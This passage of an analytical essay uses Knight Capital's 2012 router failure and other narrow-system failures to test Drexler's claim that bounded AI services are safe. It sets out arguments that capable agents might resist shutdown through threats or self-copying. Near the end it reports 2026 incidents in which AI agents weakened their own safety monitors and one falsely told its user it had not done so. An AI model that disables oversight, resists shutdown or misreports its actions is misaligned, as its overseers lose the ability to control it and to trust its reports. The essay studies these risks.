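The order router barely pursued a goal, if at all, so its failure is a reasonable test of whether systems without goals are safe. Calling bounded services "safe" could mean that they cannot do serious harm, or only that they avoid the particular dangers of goal-seeking agents or are easier for developers to make safe. The Knight case refutes the first claim, but Drexler argues only for the other two.

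### Why Drexler expects bounded services to be safer

A translation service works in separate episodes and gains nothing from what happens after it returns a text. Drexler thinks this matters because of an argument the philosopher Nick Bostrom made in 2014. Bostrom argued that things such as staying in operation, becoming more intelligent and acquiring resources would help an agent achieve a wide range of goals, so an agent might seek power even if nobody had asked it to.

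Even a goal that seems narrow can have this effect. Drexler recalls the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky remarking around 1990 that a machine trying to play the best possible game of chess might turn every resource it could reach into chess-playing machinery. "Best possible" sets no limit on the effort. But a bigger computer next year would not help a service that has to translate one sentence within a second, on a fixed amount of computing power. Drexler adds that this holds however intelligent the service is, since Bostrom himself argued that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any goal.

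Drexler also wants to keep products separate from the process that develops them. Developers train a system and then release a version that doesn't change itself in use. They can test that version extensively before release, test its components one at a time, and use other systems to look for its mistakes. If a system kept rewriting itself, the tests would soon be out of date.

Developers can limit a trained system's information, memory and computing time even when nobody understands how it works inside. A system cannot use information it has never had. In Drexler's example, nobody could work out the text of a Wikipedia article from a wordless knowledge of physics. Developers can also start the system from the same saved state for every job, so that it learns nothing from one job to the next.

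He also argues that making a system better at a bounded task can make it safer. Extra abilities use up computing power, so a developer who wants an efficient translator should end up with one that cannot plan a route for a car, just as a car built for racing cannot carry a busload of passengers. This works only if developers count the resources a system uses and its side effects when they judge it.

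SMARS does not fit this last argument very well. Power Peg stayed on Knight's servers for nine years after the firm stopped using it, because storing it took almost no resources. Drexler was thinking mainly of trained models, in which every extra ability takes up some capacity. In ordinary software, efficiency gives developers little reason to delete old functions, so someone has to decide to remove them.

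### What he concedes

Drexler expects AI services to cause many problems. They could help criminals, make products more addictive, and make it easier to build a dangerous agent. Several services working together might behave like an agent even if nobody designed them to. He also thinks faster progress makes conventional risks more urgent, and he lists unpredictable failures first. He writes that following his model "by no means guarantees benign behaviors or favorable world outcomes".

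Drexler draws no sharp line between safe services and unsafe agents. In his 2018 talk, he said that even systems that plan military tactics could count as services, and that many of them would be agents with bounded goals. A bounded service in his sense may therefore have a goal, as long as the goal is limited. SMARS was at the most limited end of this range, with a very small task and hardly any goal.

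Drexler distinguishes strategic decisions, which unfold slowly, from tactical ones, which may have to be made in an instant. For strategy, an AI system can suggest several good options and leave the choice to a person. In missile guidance and financial trading, however, waiting for a person may mean losing to a faster competitor, so he expects pressure to let machines act directly. Knight was in this position. Nobody could have approved 1,500 trades a second, and even on a normal day SMARS needed to send orders without human approval. A person therefore could not choose among proposals for each order, which is one of Drexler's main safeguards, but people could still set limits in advance.

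Drexler's example of a service gone badly wrong also involves markets. He imagines a system that learns by trial and error, has full access to the internet, and tries to maximise the flow of money into certain accounts. It might bet that a company's shares will fall and then crash a power grid to make sure they do. SMARS was different because it was not designed to plan ways of making money. But Drexler also warns that having the means to control a system does not rule out accidents, and that applies to both systems.

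Drexler is more optimistic when he discusses medical research, where he suggests that if safety need not slow development much, unsafe development is best viewed as a risk from bad actors. Knight is evidence against this. Nobody there wanted to send millions of unwanted orders, and checking the eighth server would have taken very little time. According to the SEC, other groups at Knight had written procedures for developing and installing code, but the group responsible for SMARS did not. People can neglect an easy precaution without being malicious, especially if nothing has gone wrong before. Drexler seems to have allowed for this by 2023, when he wrote that he expected the main threat to come from people and listed irresponsibility among the causes, alongside malice and the pursuit of power.

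### Who makes which claim

The idea that bounded services cannot do serious harm is more common as an impression than as an argument. The closest Drexler comes to it is a heading that describes translation as a safe service that could be superintelligent. Below it, he argues that translation avoids the classic problems of AI safety, by which he means the problems of powerful agents. His argument is consistent with the possibility that a translator with no goals could still kill a patient by getting the dose wrong on a medicine label.

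Drexler claims that bounded services avoid the particular dangers of agents, provided they stay bounded. Richard Ngo, an AI researcher who discussed the proposal with him several times, doubts that they would. In *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* (2019), Ngo accepts that developers could train many services to pursue only their immediate task. He is less sure about a service that coordinates the others on a long project, since it would need broad knowledge and might have to plan far ahead. He also imagines a company whose chief executive can no longer improve on an AI system's advice. The company might remove the executive and tell the system to maximise shareholder value, a goal with no natural end. Ngo reports that Drexler agrees this would be dangerous and considers it more relevant than other threats.

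Drexler and Ngo disagree more about whether services are easier to make safe. Drexler thinks they are, because developers can test and replace separate parts and have several systems check each other. Ngo objects that a more powerful service is harder to make safe, while weaker services are harder to combine into something that can compete with a single agent. SMARS complicates this because it had little or no intelligence but could trade very quickly with Knight's money. Ngo worries about powerful abilities, but Knight's experience suggests that what a system is connected to deserves similar attention.

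In his summary of the proposal, which he revised after comments from Drexler, Ngo wrote that early AI services could "massively disrupt financial markets". He was probably describing how much such services could change the economy, not predicting accidents like Knight's, since the same sentence mentions speeding up scientific discovery and helping to run companies.

By 2023, Drexler thought language models had made the risks of AI services more concrete and urgent, and that general-purpose agents might be easier to build than he had supposed. He still saw no persuasive reason to build a single powerful agent when a group of more limited systems could do the same work, but expected that people would probably build one anyway.

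### Which of Knight's bounds failed

The table lists five limits one might expect on an order router and shows whether Knight only stated each one or also enforced it with a separate mechanism.

| Bound | Stated | Enforced | What happened on 1 August |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Yes, trade the quantity in the parent order | No, the stop rule was part of the router | The count stayed at zero, so the router kept trading |
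| Time | Only indirectly, since the job ended when the order was full | Not before the market closed for the day | The router ran for about 45 minutes |
| Resources | Yes, a $2 million limit on the account that received the excess shares | No | The position reached $6.65 billion |
| Authority to act | Yes, trade only for customers' orders and within a price cap | Only in part, since the price cap did not cover orders for the opening auction | The cap applied to none of the 212 orders |
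| Ability to be switched off | No, staff had no procedure for halting the router | No | Staff searched for the cause while the router kept trading |

The stop rule is the hardest bound to classify. It once worked reliably, as an enforced bound would, but it was part of the software it was supposed to limit, so a change to that software could disable it. The stop rule and the time limit both depended on the router's count of how much of an order had been filled. When the router no longer registered orders as full, that one fault removed both bounds.

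The SEC wrote in a footnote to its 2013 order that one of Knight's trading groups had strategies that shut down automatically if they exceeded their limits on profit and loss. It isn't clear whether Knight had this control before the accident. If it did, the firm could probably have built something similar for SMARS.

Connecting the existing limits to an automatic stop might not have been enough. The SEC found that Knight's position limits for some trading groups ignored open orders. A group with a $2 million limit, $1.9 million of shares and open orders to buy another $5 million would be within its limit, but it would far exceed the limit if those orders were filled, so a good limit has to count open orders too.

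Some bounds held throughout. As far as the SEC's account shows, SMARS traded only in stocks that customers had asked to trade. It didn't move into other markets or find new ways to get money, because it had no ability to do so. Drexler's arguments about information and abilities support this kind of limit best. But limiting what a system can do doesn't limit how often it does it, and SMARS needed no new ability to repeat a permitted action four million times.

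Restricting information contributed to the loss. SMARS needed the record that the parent orders were full in order to stop sending orders, but never received it. Drexler recommends giving each system only the information relevant to its task, which makes sense if the developers know what the task requires.

### What one counterexample can show

One counterexample would refute the claim that no bounded service can do serious harm. SMARS is a counterexample if it was bounded and the harm was serious. The accident nearly destroyed a firm with about 1,400 employees, which is serious by any ordinary standard, even if one expects bounded services to do much less harm than a powerful agent could.

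Before the accident, most people would have called a router bounded if each of its jobs had a definite end and it could only trade shares. A defender of the claim might reply that SMARS was not really bounded, because nothing enforced its limits. But if the accident is what proves that SMARS was unbounded, the claim can never be wrong, and no one can use it to decide which systems to trust.

The defender could instead require enforced bounds from the start. The claim is then much more plausible, though the safety comes from the enforcement. Even then, a limit can work as designed and still be too loose. Citigroup's hard blocks worked in 2022, but they let through nearly $200 billion of an order that should have been for $58 million.

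The case does not contradict the second claim, that bounded services avoid the particular dangers of agents. SMARS did not try to gain resources or keep itself running, and Knight's staff did not have to outwit it. This only weakly supports the claim, because nobody would have expected a simple order router to seek power. A highly capable system with a bounded task would be a better test.

The third claim is a comparison, which makes it harder to test. Let *e* be the effort that developers put into safety, *S*(*e*) the risk from a service after that effort, and *A*(*e*) the risk from an agent that does the same work. The claim is then:

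*S*(*e*) < *A*(*e*) for the same *e*

The Knight case is a single observation of a service that had received very little effort, and it provides no data on agents. It shows that *S* can be well above zero when *e* is small, which Drexler would accept. It also somewhat supports the claim, because the missing precautions, such as comparing the child orders with the parent order, were simple.

The case suggests a problem with relying on the third claim. If people believe that services are easier to make safe, they may put less effort into them, and the comparison will no longer be between systems with the same *e*. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a service has a 1% chance of a serious accident each year with good checks and a 5% chance without them, while an agent has a 3% chance with good checks. The service is safer if both have good checks, but a service without them is more dangerous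 than an agent with them. Knight's reviewers overlooked the possibility that SMARS might malfunction, perhaps because its task seemed too routine to worry about.

### An early argument about Knight and AI

People were arguing about what Knight implied for AI before Drexler published his report. In a 2016 online discussion about AlphaGo, Google's Go-playing program, one participant argued that companies would hesitate to let an AI system make important decisions, because shareholders and insurers would blame management for its mistakes. Another offered algorithmic trading as a counterexample, saying that firms already trusted software with enormous sums and that one of them had lost $440 million in less than an hour.

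A sceptic replied that people watched trading systems and that separate risk controls limited what the systems could do. The sceptic said the Knight loss had "nothing to do with AI" and that people could make equally expensive mistakes by typing a few extra zeros.

The sceptic was right that the fault involved no AI in the usual sense, because SMARS had not learned anything and made no sophisticated decisions. The comparison with typing mistakes is also fair, since Citigroup's trader later made one. But the discussion was about whether companies would give software the power to lose large sums, and Knight had done so. Whether the software was intelligent makes little difference to that question. The sceptic was wrong about separate controls in this case, because Knight had no automatic control capable of stopping the router, as the SEC had reported more than two years earlier.

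The discussion then turned to whether simple controls could restrain a more capable system. The sceptic's example was a filter that rejects any trade above a certain size. Someone pointed out that an AI system could split a large trade into two smaller ones, each just below the limit. The sceptic objected that this was a worry about malicious AI in the future, not about the trading systems of the day.

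Both of them missed how ordinary this problem is. The SMARS router was built to split orders, so its trades would have passed almost any filter on the size of a single trade, even though the splitting wasn't meant to evade one. Splitting a trade would not have got it past a cap on the total position.

The sceptic also argued that the sophisticated part of most trading systems only predicts prices, and that turning the predictions into trades is usually straightforward. This may well be true, but it is not very reassuring, because Knight lost its money through SMARS, which belonged to the straightforward part.

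### Systems that only answer questions

The sceptic's division between predicting and acting resembles a 2025 safety proposal by the deep-learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio and several co-authors. Their "Scientist AI" would be designed to understand the world without choosing actions in it. One part would develop theories that explain the available data, and another would use those theories to answer questions, giving probabilities to show the uncertainty in its answers. They described such a system as safe by design.

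That phrase sounds like the claim that the system could do no serious harm, but their main concern was that people might lose control of powerful agents, so it makes more sense as an ambitious version of the second claim. Their proposal is stricter than Drexler's in one respect, because he allows agents among his services as long as their tasks are bounded.

A Scientist AI would be unable to send orders, a bound that SMARS could not have had because a router that cannot send orders is useless. But a Scientist AI's answers would matter only if someone acted on them. In a trading firm, that would probably mean connecting it to a router, and a mistake in the connection could cause a loss as large as Knight's even if the Scientist AI itself were safe.

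Bengio and his co-authors also suggested using a Scientist AI as a guardrail for agents. It would estimate the probability that a proposed action would cause harm, and block the action if the probability was too high. This would be an enforced bound, and much more flexible than a fixed limit. To stop Knight's losses, however, it would have needed to assess the combined effect of the trades. Knight lost about $115 per trade on average, so a guardrail that assessed each trade separately might have blocked none of them.

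### Whether learned systems are harder to bound

Knight's programmers wrote SMARS by hand, whereas most current AI systems learn their behaviour from data. A learned router would probably be harder to check by inspecting its internals. In a program like Power Peg, an engineer can check whether the line that updates the count is in the right place. In a trained model, the tendency to stop at the right quantity may be spread over millions of numbers, and nobody can identify any one of them as the stop rule.

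Testing would also be more difficult. Power Peg's fault occurred every time, so one small test order would have revealed it. A learned router might stop correctly almost always and fail only in unusual conditions. If it fails in a fraction *p* of orders, the chance that it passes *n* independent tests is:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ

For this chance to fall to 5%, *n* must be about 3/*p*. Ruling out a failure rate of one in 10,000 with 95% confidence would therefore take about 30,000 tests without a failure. Even then, the result would apply only if the test orders resembled the real ones, and Knight's accident happened on the first day of a new programme.

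Unused abilities are another difficulty. In 2019, Drexler wrote that a system would reliably lack abilities far from its task, so a translation system, for example, would be unable to steer a vehicle. Language models have made this less true. By 2023, he noted that a single model could translate, write code and answer medical questions, although he thought that further training and instructions could still keep it to a particular task. A company that uses such a model only for translation therefore has many abilities it doesn't use. Power Peg was also unused until orders for the new retail function reached the one server that still had its code. The comparison is loose, but in both cases an input meant for one function can trigger behaviour that nobody meant to use.

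Limits imposed from outside the router depend much less on how it works. A program that adds up the firm's positions and blocks further orders at $100 million works the same way whether a programmer wrote the router or a training process produced it. This is probably the best reply to the worry that learned systems are too opaque to control, and it is close to Drexler's own.

The claim about bounded services has an important exception. If developers reward a learned router for filling orders quickly, training may teach it to send kinds of order that get past the limit, perhaps because they go through an account that the limit does not cover. This could happen without the router understanding the limit or wanting to defeat it. Drexler's separation of development from use would help, because a fixed version could not learn new ways past the limit after its release. Developers would still have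 to find the ones it had already learned.

Knight's case was also unusually easy because a router's limit can be stated as a number of shares. A service that gives medical advice or writes software can do harm that can't be counted, and its developers may have to use another learned system to recognise that harm. The enforced bound would then be about as hard to inspect as the service it was supposed to limit.

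## Other narrow systems that failed in the same way

In at least five other cases, a system with a small, fixed task caused serious damage because of a fault that nobody had noticed. The systems were a rocket's guidance software, a Chinese broker's trading program, an airliner's flight-control function, a security software update, and a program that kept network addresses up to date at Amazon. The airliner case led to 346 deaths. None of these systems pursued a goal, except in the weak sense that a thermostat does. Some resemble Knight's router closely and others only loosely. Because all five are failures, they can't show how often narrow systems go wrong.

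### Ariane 5, 1996

The first Ariane 5 rocket broke up on 4 June 1996 because of a function that had no use in flight. The rocket's guidance depended on two identical units, one active and one in reserve, which measured its motion and orientation. An alignment function calibrated these measurements before launch. The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996) states that the function "serves no purpose" after lift-off, but it kept running for about 40 seconds of the flight.

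On the earlier Ariane 4, engineers let the alignment software keep running so that launch teams could restart a countdown paused in its last few seconds without waiting 45 minutes or more for a new alignment. Launch teams used this feature once, in 1989. Ariane 5 had a different launch sequence and didn't need the feature, but the engineers kept it, presumably because they didn't want to change software that worked.

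The function converted a value related to horizontal speed into a format that cannot hold a number above 32,767. The engineers had identified seven values that might grow too large for such a conversion, but they protected only four, partly to limit the load on the computer. The other three were safe on Ariane 4, as the engineers had thought, but Ariane 5 gained horizontal speed five times as fast, and nobody had tested the units with its flight path. About 37 seconds into the launch sequence, the value exceeded the limit.

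The software shut the unit down, as specified. The reserve unit failed first, and the active one, running the same code, failed about 0.05 seconds later. The active unit then sent diagnostic data, which the main computer treated as flight data. The computer swivelled the engine nozzles to correct a deviation that had not happened, and the rocket broke up about two seconds later. The break-up triggered the automatic self-destruct, as intended, and debris fell over about 12 square kilometres. The board did not give a monetary value for the rocket or its payload.

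Knight lost money because nothing halted its router, whereas Ariane 5 failed because a processor did halt. The board wrote that the decision to stop the processor "finally proved fatal", and it recommended that such units keep sending their best estimates. A trading firm can usually stop sending orders safely, but a rocket in flight can't do without guidance, so an automatic halt is only useful if the system has something safe to fall back on. The board's first recommendation, to run no software function in flight unless the flight needs it, applies better to Knight. A similar rule for Knight's servers would have removed Power Peg in 2003.

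### Everbright Securities, 2013

The closest match to Knight came a year later in Shanghai, where Everbright Securities, a large state-controlled broker, used a program to profit from small price differences between a fund and the shares it holds. The finance scholar Ouyang explains the method in *光大乌龙指* ("Everbright's fat finger"). The fund follows 180 shares, so its price should stay close to their weighted average. If the fund becomes more expensive than the shares, a trader can buy the shares, exchange them for units of the fund, and sell the units at once. The gap may close within moments, so only a computer is fast enough.

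On 16 August 2013, Everbright's program sent unintended orders to buy 23.4 billion yuan (about $3.8 billion) of shares. The orders went directly to the exchange, and about 7.3 billion yuan of them went through. The Chinese securities regulator, quoted in WatersTechnology's *CSRC Widens Everbright Glitch Probe*, blamed "program call errors and quota control failure". This seems to mean that the program ran a function at the wrong time and its limit on orders did not work.

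The Shanghai Stock Exchange's main index rose by 5.96 percent between 11:05 and 11:07, according to the exchange's *SSE Q&A on “Incident of Everbright Securities” on August 16*. Shares in several of China's largest companies reached the highest price the exchange allowed that day. CNNMoney (2013) reported that many observers suspected a typing error. The rise led many other investors to buy, according to China Daily's *Regulator sets final penalties for trading error by Everbright* (2013).

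Everbright's staff stopped the program by pulling out power plugs, according to the headline of Caixin's *The Day Everbright Had to Pull Power Plugs to Stop Erroneous Trading* (2013). This method was crude, but Knight's engineers might have saved the firm a lot of money by doing the same.

China Everbright did not announce its mistake until 14:19. That day, it sold 1.85 billion yuan of shares through funds, while other investors may still not have known why prices had jumped. The regulator fined it 523 million yuan ($85.5 million) for insider trading, according to CNNMoney's *China Everbright fined for insider trading* (2013), and banned four former executives from the industry for life.

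Chen (2013) reported in *Error costs Everbright millions* that Everbright had begun designing the faulty program in June and had used it for fewer than 15 trading days. The regulator found that the firm had not tested the program enough and had never included the department that ran it in its risk control system. Knight's controls had a similar gap at the router.

### The Boeing 737 MAX, 2018 and 2019

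Boeing's 737 MAX airliner had a function called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). If the nose pointed too high relative to the oncoming air, MCAS pushed the nose down by moving the horizontal stabilizer, a surface on the tail. The aircraft had two sensors for this angle, but MCAS used only one at a time. If that sensor gave a false reading, MCAS could push the nose down during normal flight.

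The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) describes three flights on which this happened. On 28 October 2018, a mechanic fitted a Lion Air aircraft in Indonesia with a refurbished sensor that read about 21 degrees too high. On the next flight, MCAS kept pushing the nose down until a third pilot travelling in the cockpit told the crew to use two switches that cut power to the stabilizer. They landed safely. The captain reported some of the warnings, but not the use of the switches.

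The next day, another Lion Air crew took off in the same aircraft. MCAS activated more than 20 times before the plane crashed into the sea, killing all 189 people on board. A diver also died during the search for the victims. On 10 March 2019, a false reading set off MCAS four times on an Ethiopian Airlines flight, which crashed six minutes after take-off and killed 157 people.

MCAS had a limit on each activation but not on the total movement. Boeing first allowed it to move the stabilizer 0.6 degrees at a time, then raised this to 2.5 degrees after flight tests. The stabilizer could move at most 4.2 degrees in the nose-down direction, so two uncorrected activations were enough to reach the extreme position. As at Knight, each step was a normal size and only the total was wrong. A pilot can normally interrupt an electric nose-down command by pulling back on the control column, but Boeing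 had made this protection inactive while MCAS was operating.

When the pilots raised the nose, MCAS pushed it down again a few seconds later. It did this only because the false reading was still there, though it may have seemed to the pilots to be fighting them, as an agent with a goal might. When the crew of the earlier flight cut the power, MCAS did nothing to restore it. People who watch a system repeatedly undo their corrections therefore can't conclude that it has a goal or would resist being switched off.

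Boeing relied on pilots to notice and correct a mistaken activation of MCAS, but did not describe the system in their manual. According to SKYbrary's *B38M, en-route south east of Addis Ababa Ethiopia, 2019*, investigators of the Ethiopian crash concluded that the crew could not have recovered without a suitable procedure or training. Airlines kept flying the 737 MAX for more than four months after the first crash, until regulators grounded it in March 2019.

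Democratic staff wrote the House report, and Boeing and the US aviation regulator both suggested that the aircraft had met the rules. That disagreement is about who was to blame, and it casts little doubt on what MCAS did.

### The CrowdStrike update, 2024

The American firm CrowdStrike makes software that monitors computers for signs of an attack. It regularly sends this software small files of new patterns to look for. On 19 July 2024, one of these files crashed more than 8.5 million Windows computers (Vumetric, *CrowdStrike engages external experts, details causes of massive outage*, 2024).

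CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) attributes the crash to a mismatch between the 21 fields in a type of pattern introduced in February and the 20 values the software supplied to compare with them. This did no harm while the last field held a wildcard, which matches anything, because the software did not need to look up a 21st value. CrowdStrike used a wildcard there in its tests and in the four patterns it released in March and April. A pattern in the July file had a specific entry in that field, so the software tried to read a 21st value from a list of 20, reached memory beyond the end of the list, and crashed. Windows crashed too, because part of the software ran in the kernel, the core of the operating system.

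A second system gives little protection if it has the same flaw as the first. Before releasing a file, CrowdStrike ran it through a validator, a program that looks for errors, but the validator also assumed that the software would supply 21 values. The backup unit on Ariane 5 had a similar weakness.

CrowdStrike released the file at 04:09 UTC and withdrew it at 05:27, according to its *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024). If all 8.5 million computers received it in those 78 minutes, the average was about 109,000 a minute. Withdrawing the file protected computers that had not yet received it, but did not repair the others. Ten days later, about 99 percent of the installations of the firm's software on Windows were online again.

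The firm already released new versions of its software in stages, first to its own staff and then to early adopters, but it did not do this with pattern files, which it classed as configuration data, not code. A staged release would probably have limited the crash to a small group of computers. Staged installation had not helped Knight, however, because early stages reveal a fault only if they include whatever triggers it.

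### The Amazon outage, 2025

Late on 19 October 2025, customers of Amazon Web Services (AWS), which rents out computing power, lost access to the DynamoDB database service in Northern Virginia. Other computers could no longer find the database because its entry in the domain name system (DNS), which links names to network addresses, was empty. The computers that ran the database had not failed.

AWS kept these entries up to date automatically. One program, the Planner, regularly wrote a new plan of which addresses to use. Three copies of another program, the Enactor, put the plans into effect, so that the work could continue if one copy failed. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* explains how two of the copies got in each other's way. With invented plan numbers, the sequence was this:

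1. The first Enactor checked that plan 100 was newer than the plan in use and began to apply it, but unusual delays slowed it down.
2. The Planner wrote more plans, and the second Enactor quickly applied plan 120 everywhere.
3. The first Enactor reached DynamoDB's entry and replaced plan 120 with plan 100, because it did not repeat its check.
4. The second Enactor deleted plans that were much older than 120, including plan 100, which was now in use.

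Deleting that plan removed every address at once. It also prevented every Enactor from applying a new plan, so engineers had to repair the system by hand. They identified the problem in 50 minutes and restored the entries after two hours and 37 minutes.

Other services took much longer to recover. AWS normally checks every few minutes on the physical servers that host customers' virtual machines. These checks depended on DynamoDB, and after the outage so many servers needed to re-register that attempts expired before finishing. The retries added to the queue. AWS had no established procedure for clearing this backlog, and the whole disruption lasted about 14 and a half hours. InfoQ (2025) reports that it affected most AWS services in the region, and heise's *AWS Outage* reports that the messaging service Signal was down for hours. AWS did not estimate the cost.

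The fault occurred only after an unlikely combination of delays, so ordinary tests could easily miss it. *Software is Infrastructure* (Bernardi, Francalanza and colleagues, 2025) quotes Amazon engineers on an earlier DynamoDB bug that "passed unnoticed through extensive design reviews, code reviews, and testing". The paper recommends formal verification, a mathematical proof that a program does what it should. Such a proof can cover every possible order of events, at least in a model of the program. Verification would have been less useful at Knight, where the new code worked and the faulty server was running the old code.

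AWS switched off the Planner and the Enactors worldwide until it could fix them. Faulty health checks had also taken working equipment out of service during the outage, so AWS announced a limit on how much capacity one of its load balancers, which spread traffic across servers, can remove when health checks fail.

### Four features of the Knight case

The table compares the cases on four features of Knight's accident.

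| System | How long the fault lay unnoticed | Faster than people could follow | Authority wider than the task needed | Independent check on output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knight's router | Seven years | Yes, it passed the $2 million limit in about a second | Yes, it could trade any amount with the firm's money | None |
| Ariane 5 alignment function | For years, through the flights of Ariane 4 | Yes, the rocket broke up in about two seconds | Yes, a calibration function could shut down guidance | None, since the reserve unit ran the same code |
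| Everbright's program | Less than 15 trading days | Yes, the index rose by almost 6 percent in two minutes | Yes, it could order far more than its quota | None that worked |
| MCAS | 17 months of airline service | Partly, since one crew stopped it | Yes, repeated activations could reach the extreme position | Only the pilots |
| CrowdStrike's update | Almost five months | Yes, computers crashed soon after receiving it | Debatable | A validator with the same wrong assumption |
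| Amazon's Enactors | Not reported | Yes, the addresses vanished at once | Yes, they could delete a plan in use | A check that was out of date |

Everbright clearly lacks the long-hidden fault. A firm that removed all its old code would still have been exposed to an accident like Everbright's.

It is less clear whether MCAS acted too fast for people to stop it. The crew that survived took almost four minutes and 12 activations to find the solution, so the pilots had some time to act, as Knight's engineers did. In both cases, people noticed a problem quite early but did not understand it. At Amazon, by contrast, even a perfect operator could only have shortened the outage.

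Authority is the hardest feature to judge. CrowdStrike argues that security software needs kernel access to see and block attacks, and that Windows did not yet offer a full alternative. If so, the software had no more authority than its task required, and the sensible remedy was to handle errors better and release updates gradually.

Enforced limits on total activity would have dealt with only about half of these failures. They would have contained Knight's router, Everbright's program and MCAS, which all did too much of something they were allowed to do. On Ariane 5, at CrowdStrike and at Amazon, the damage came from something that stopped working. Such a limit would not have saved the rocket, because its guidance units needed to keep running.

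### What five failures cannot show

Nobody keeps a count of narrow systems that run without harm. Bernardi and colleagues cite an analysis of 606 software failures at 314 companies, with estimated losses of $1.7 trillion. These figures give a useful indication of scale, but calculating a failure rate would also require the number of programs that worked. Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D (2026) list Knight and MCAS together in a section on real-world failures in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, and a list of that kind also leaves out the systems that worked.

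The gap also makes it hard to tell how dangerous each feature is. Suppose an industry runs 1,000 narrow systems, five of them fail badly, and all five lacked an independent check. If 795 of the safe systems also lacked one, then five out of 800 unchecked systems failed, or about 0.6%. If only 45 did, then five out of 50 failed, or 10%. Someone who studied only the five failures could not tell these situations apart.

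Two of the features, an unnoticed fault and the lack of an effective check, are also almost bound to appear in any list of disasters. Engineers usually fix the faults they notice, so the faults that cause accidents tend to be ones they missed. An effective check would have kept the accident small, and a small accident would probably not have led to an official inquiry. Citigroup's error in 2022 is a partial exception, since its controls worked in part and regulators still investigated. The other two features, speed and wide authority, are a little more informative because a serious failure could easily lack them.

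Bernardi and colleagues describe a slower failure. From 2009 until 2018, some women in England did not receive invitations to a final breast cancer screening because the screening programme and its computer system defined a woman's age differently. A 2018 estimate was that the error might have shortened the lives of 135 to 270 women. An automatic halt would have been little use, because the error was a failure to send letters.

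Comparing the same system before and after a change avoids some of these problems. The alignment software flew safely on Ariane 4 and failed on the first Ariane 5. CrowdStrike's software handled four patterns of the new type without trouble and crashed when a later one used the 21st field. In both cases the faulty code stayed the same, but its input changed. A long record of safe operation is therefore good evidence that a system is safe only while it receives the kind of input it has handled before.

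## How large the harm from systems without goals can become

A defender of bounded services can argue that Knight's router did serious harm but that very little of it reached the rest of society. Knight lost its independence, but nobody died and prices returned to normal within a day. People who worry about goal-seeking agents fear far larger harms, including a permanent loss of human control. If failures of systems without goals never grow beyond the scale of one company, insurers and regulators can probably deal with them.

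The reply is right about Knight. Whether it holds for other systems depends on what kept the damage down.

### What kept the loss within one firm

Knight's capital and credit limited the damage only indirectly. Its capital helped determine who bore the loss but did not stop the router. In 2012, American brokers paid for shares three business days after buying them, so the router could build a position of more than four times the firm's equity before Knight had to pay. Other firms began refusing to trade with Knight only after they heard about the loss.

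Knight had roughly $1.5 billion in equity. At the average pace of about $10 million a minute, the loss would have used that up in about two and a half hours. If the loss had grown with the square of the time, because each purchase pushed prices up further, it would have taken 80 minutes. Further losses would have started to fall on Knight's creditors and on the clearing house, which guarantees trades between brokers. The trading day lasts six and a half hours, so outsiders escaped these losses partly because Knight's staff halted the router within the first hour.

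It mattered more that the router, SMARS, could only send share orders, so it could do no further damage once the exchanges closed for the day.

The router also did nothing to prevent Knight's staff from switching it off. The trading ended once they disconnected it, and they did not have to search for copies of the program.

### Why a capable agent might resist correction

A capable agent might not be so easy to stop. In *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*, the AI researcher Steve Omohundro (2016) uses the example of a machine whose goal is to play good chess. It can't play while it is off, so it should try to stay on. By the same reasoning, it should resist anyone who wants to give it a different goal.

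*The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) gives two conditions for an agent to have an instrumental reason to keep running, meaning a reason that comes from its goal. The goal must extend some way into the future, and the agent must be able to do something useful for that goal if it is still running. The agent then has this reason even if it places no value on its own survival. Bostrom expects more intelligent agents to be more likely to recognise such reasons.

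In simplified form, an agent has a reason to resist if:

*p* − *q* > *c*

Here *p* is the agent's chance of achieving its goal if it keeps running, *q* is its chance if people stop it, and *c* is what it loses by resisting, in the same units. For the chess machine, *q* is zero, so resisting is worthwhile for almost any value of *c*. Suppose instead that an agent has to buy 500 shares by the end of the day. Its estimated chance of success is 95% if it keeps running and 90% if staff switch it off and finish the order by hand. The difference is only 0.05, so a small *c* is enough to make resisting pointless.

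An agent therefore has less reason to resist if its goal is limited and people are ready to take over. It may still have some reason, because it can never be entirely certain that its task is done, as in Soares's example of the enchanted broom.

Omohundro allows for exceptions, such as a machine whose goal is to turn itself off, but thinks they are irrelevant to most real systems. In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow used decision theory to test the wider argument on agents with randomly chosen desires. He found that rationality would bias them towards choices that leave less to chance and towards keeping the desires they have. This is only a tendency, so a developer can't use it to predict whether a particular agent will resist being shut down. But *The shutdown problem* points out that a digital agent would have many ways to resist, including making threats and copying itself to other servers.

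### The monitoring incidents of October 2026

Working systems now provide some evidence, though it is hard to interpret. OpenAI reported in October 2026 that two of its agents, while doing internal coding jobs, had weakened the systems that monitor them for misbehaviour. According to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026), the agents considered whether to preserve the safeguards but treated routine instructions as permission to weaken them. One agent then falsely told its user that it had not done so. The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026) adds that OpenAI had seen several other cases in which agents launched software with monitoring switched off.

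OpenAI said the behaviour could be an example of "benign" over-persistence, in which an agent pursues its task too hard but is not trying to escape oversight. The company had not yet determined whether the agents were following instructions too eagerly or tended to evade monitoring, and it was developing tests for the latter.

Neither incident shows an agent resisting shutdown, since nobody appears to have been trying to shut it down. The false denial is the most worrying detail, but it is weak evidence of a plan, because language models also give wrong accounts of their work when they have nothing to gain. If OpenAI's benign explanation is correct, the incidents partly resemble Knight's 2005 change to SMARS, when programmers disabled a stop rule during other work. But Knight's programmers apparently did not notice they had disabled it, whereas the agents had considered the safeguards first.

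When an agent disables a monitor, its reason matters less to the people relying on the monitor than the fact that it is off. Persistence can be dangerous even in an agent with no wish to escape. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) warns that persistence gives long-running models more opportunities to take unwanted actions. OpenAI paused internal access to one such model after seeing failures that its tests had missed. It restored limited access after adding new tests and monitoring that follows an entire task.

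### Whether the same limits would hold elsewhere

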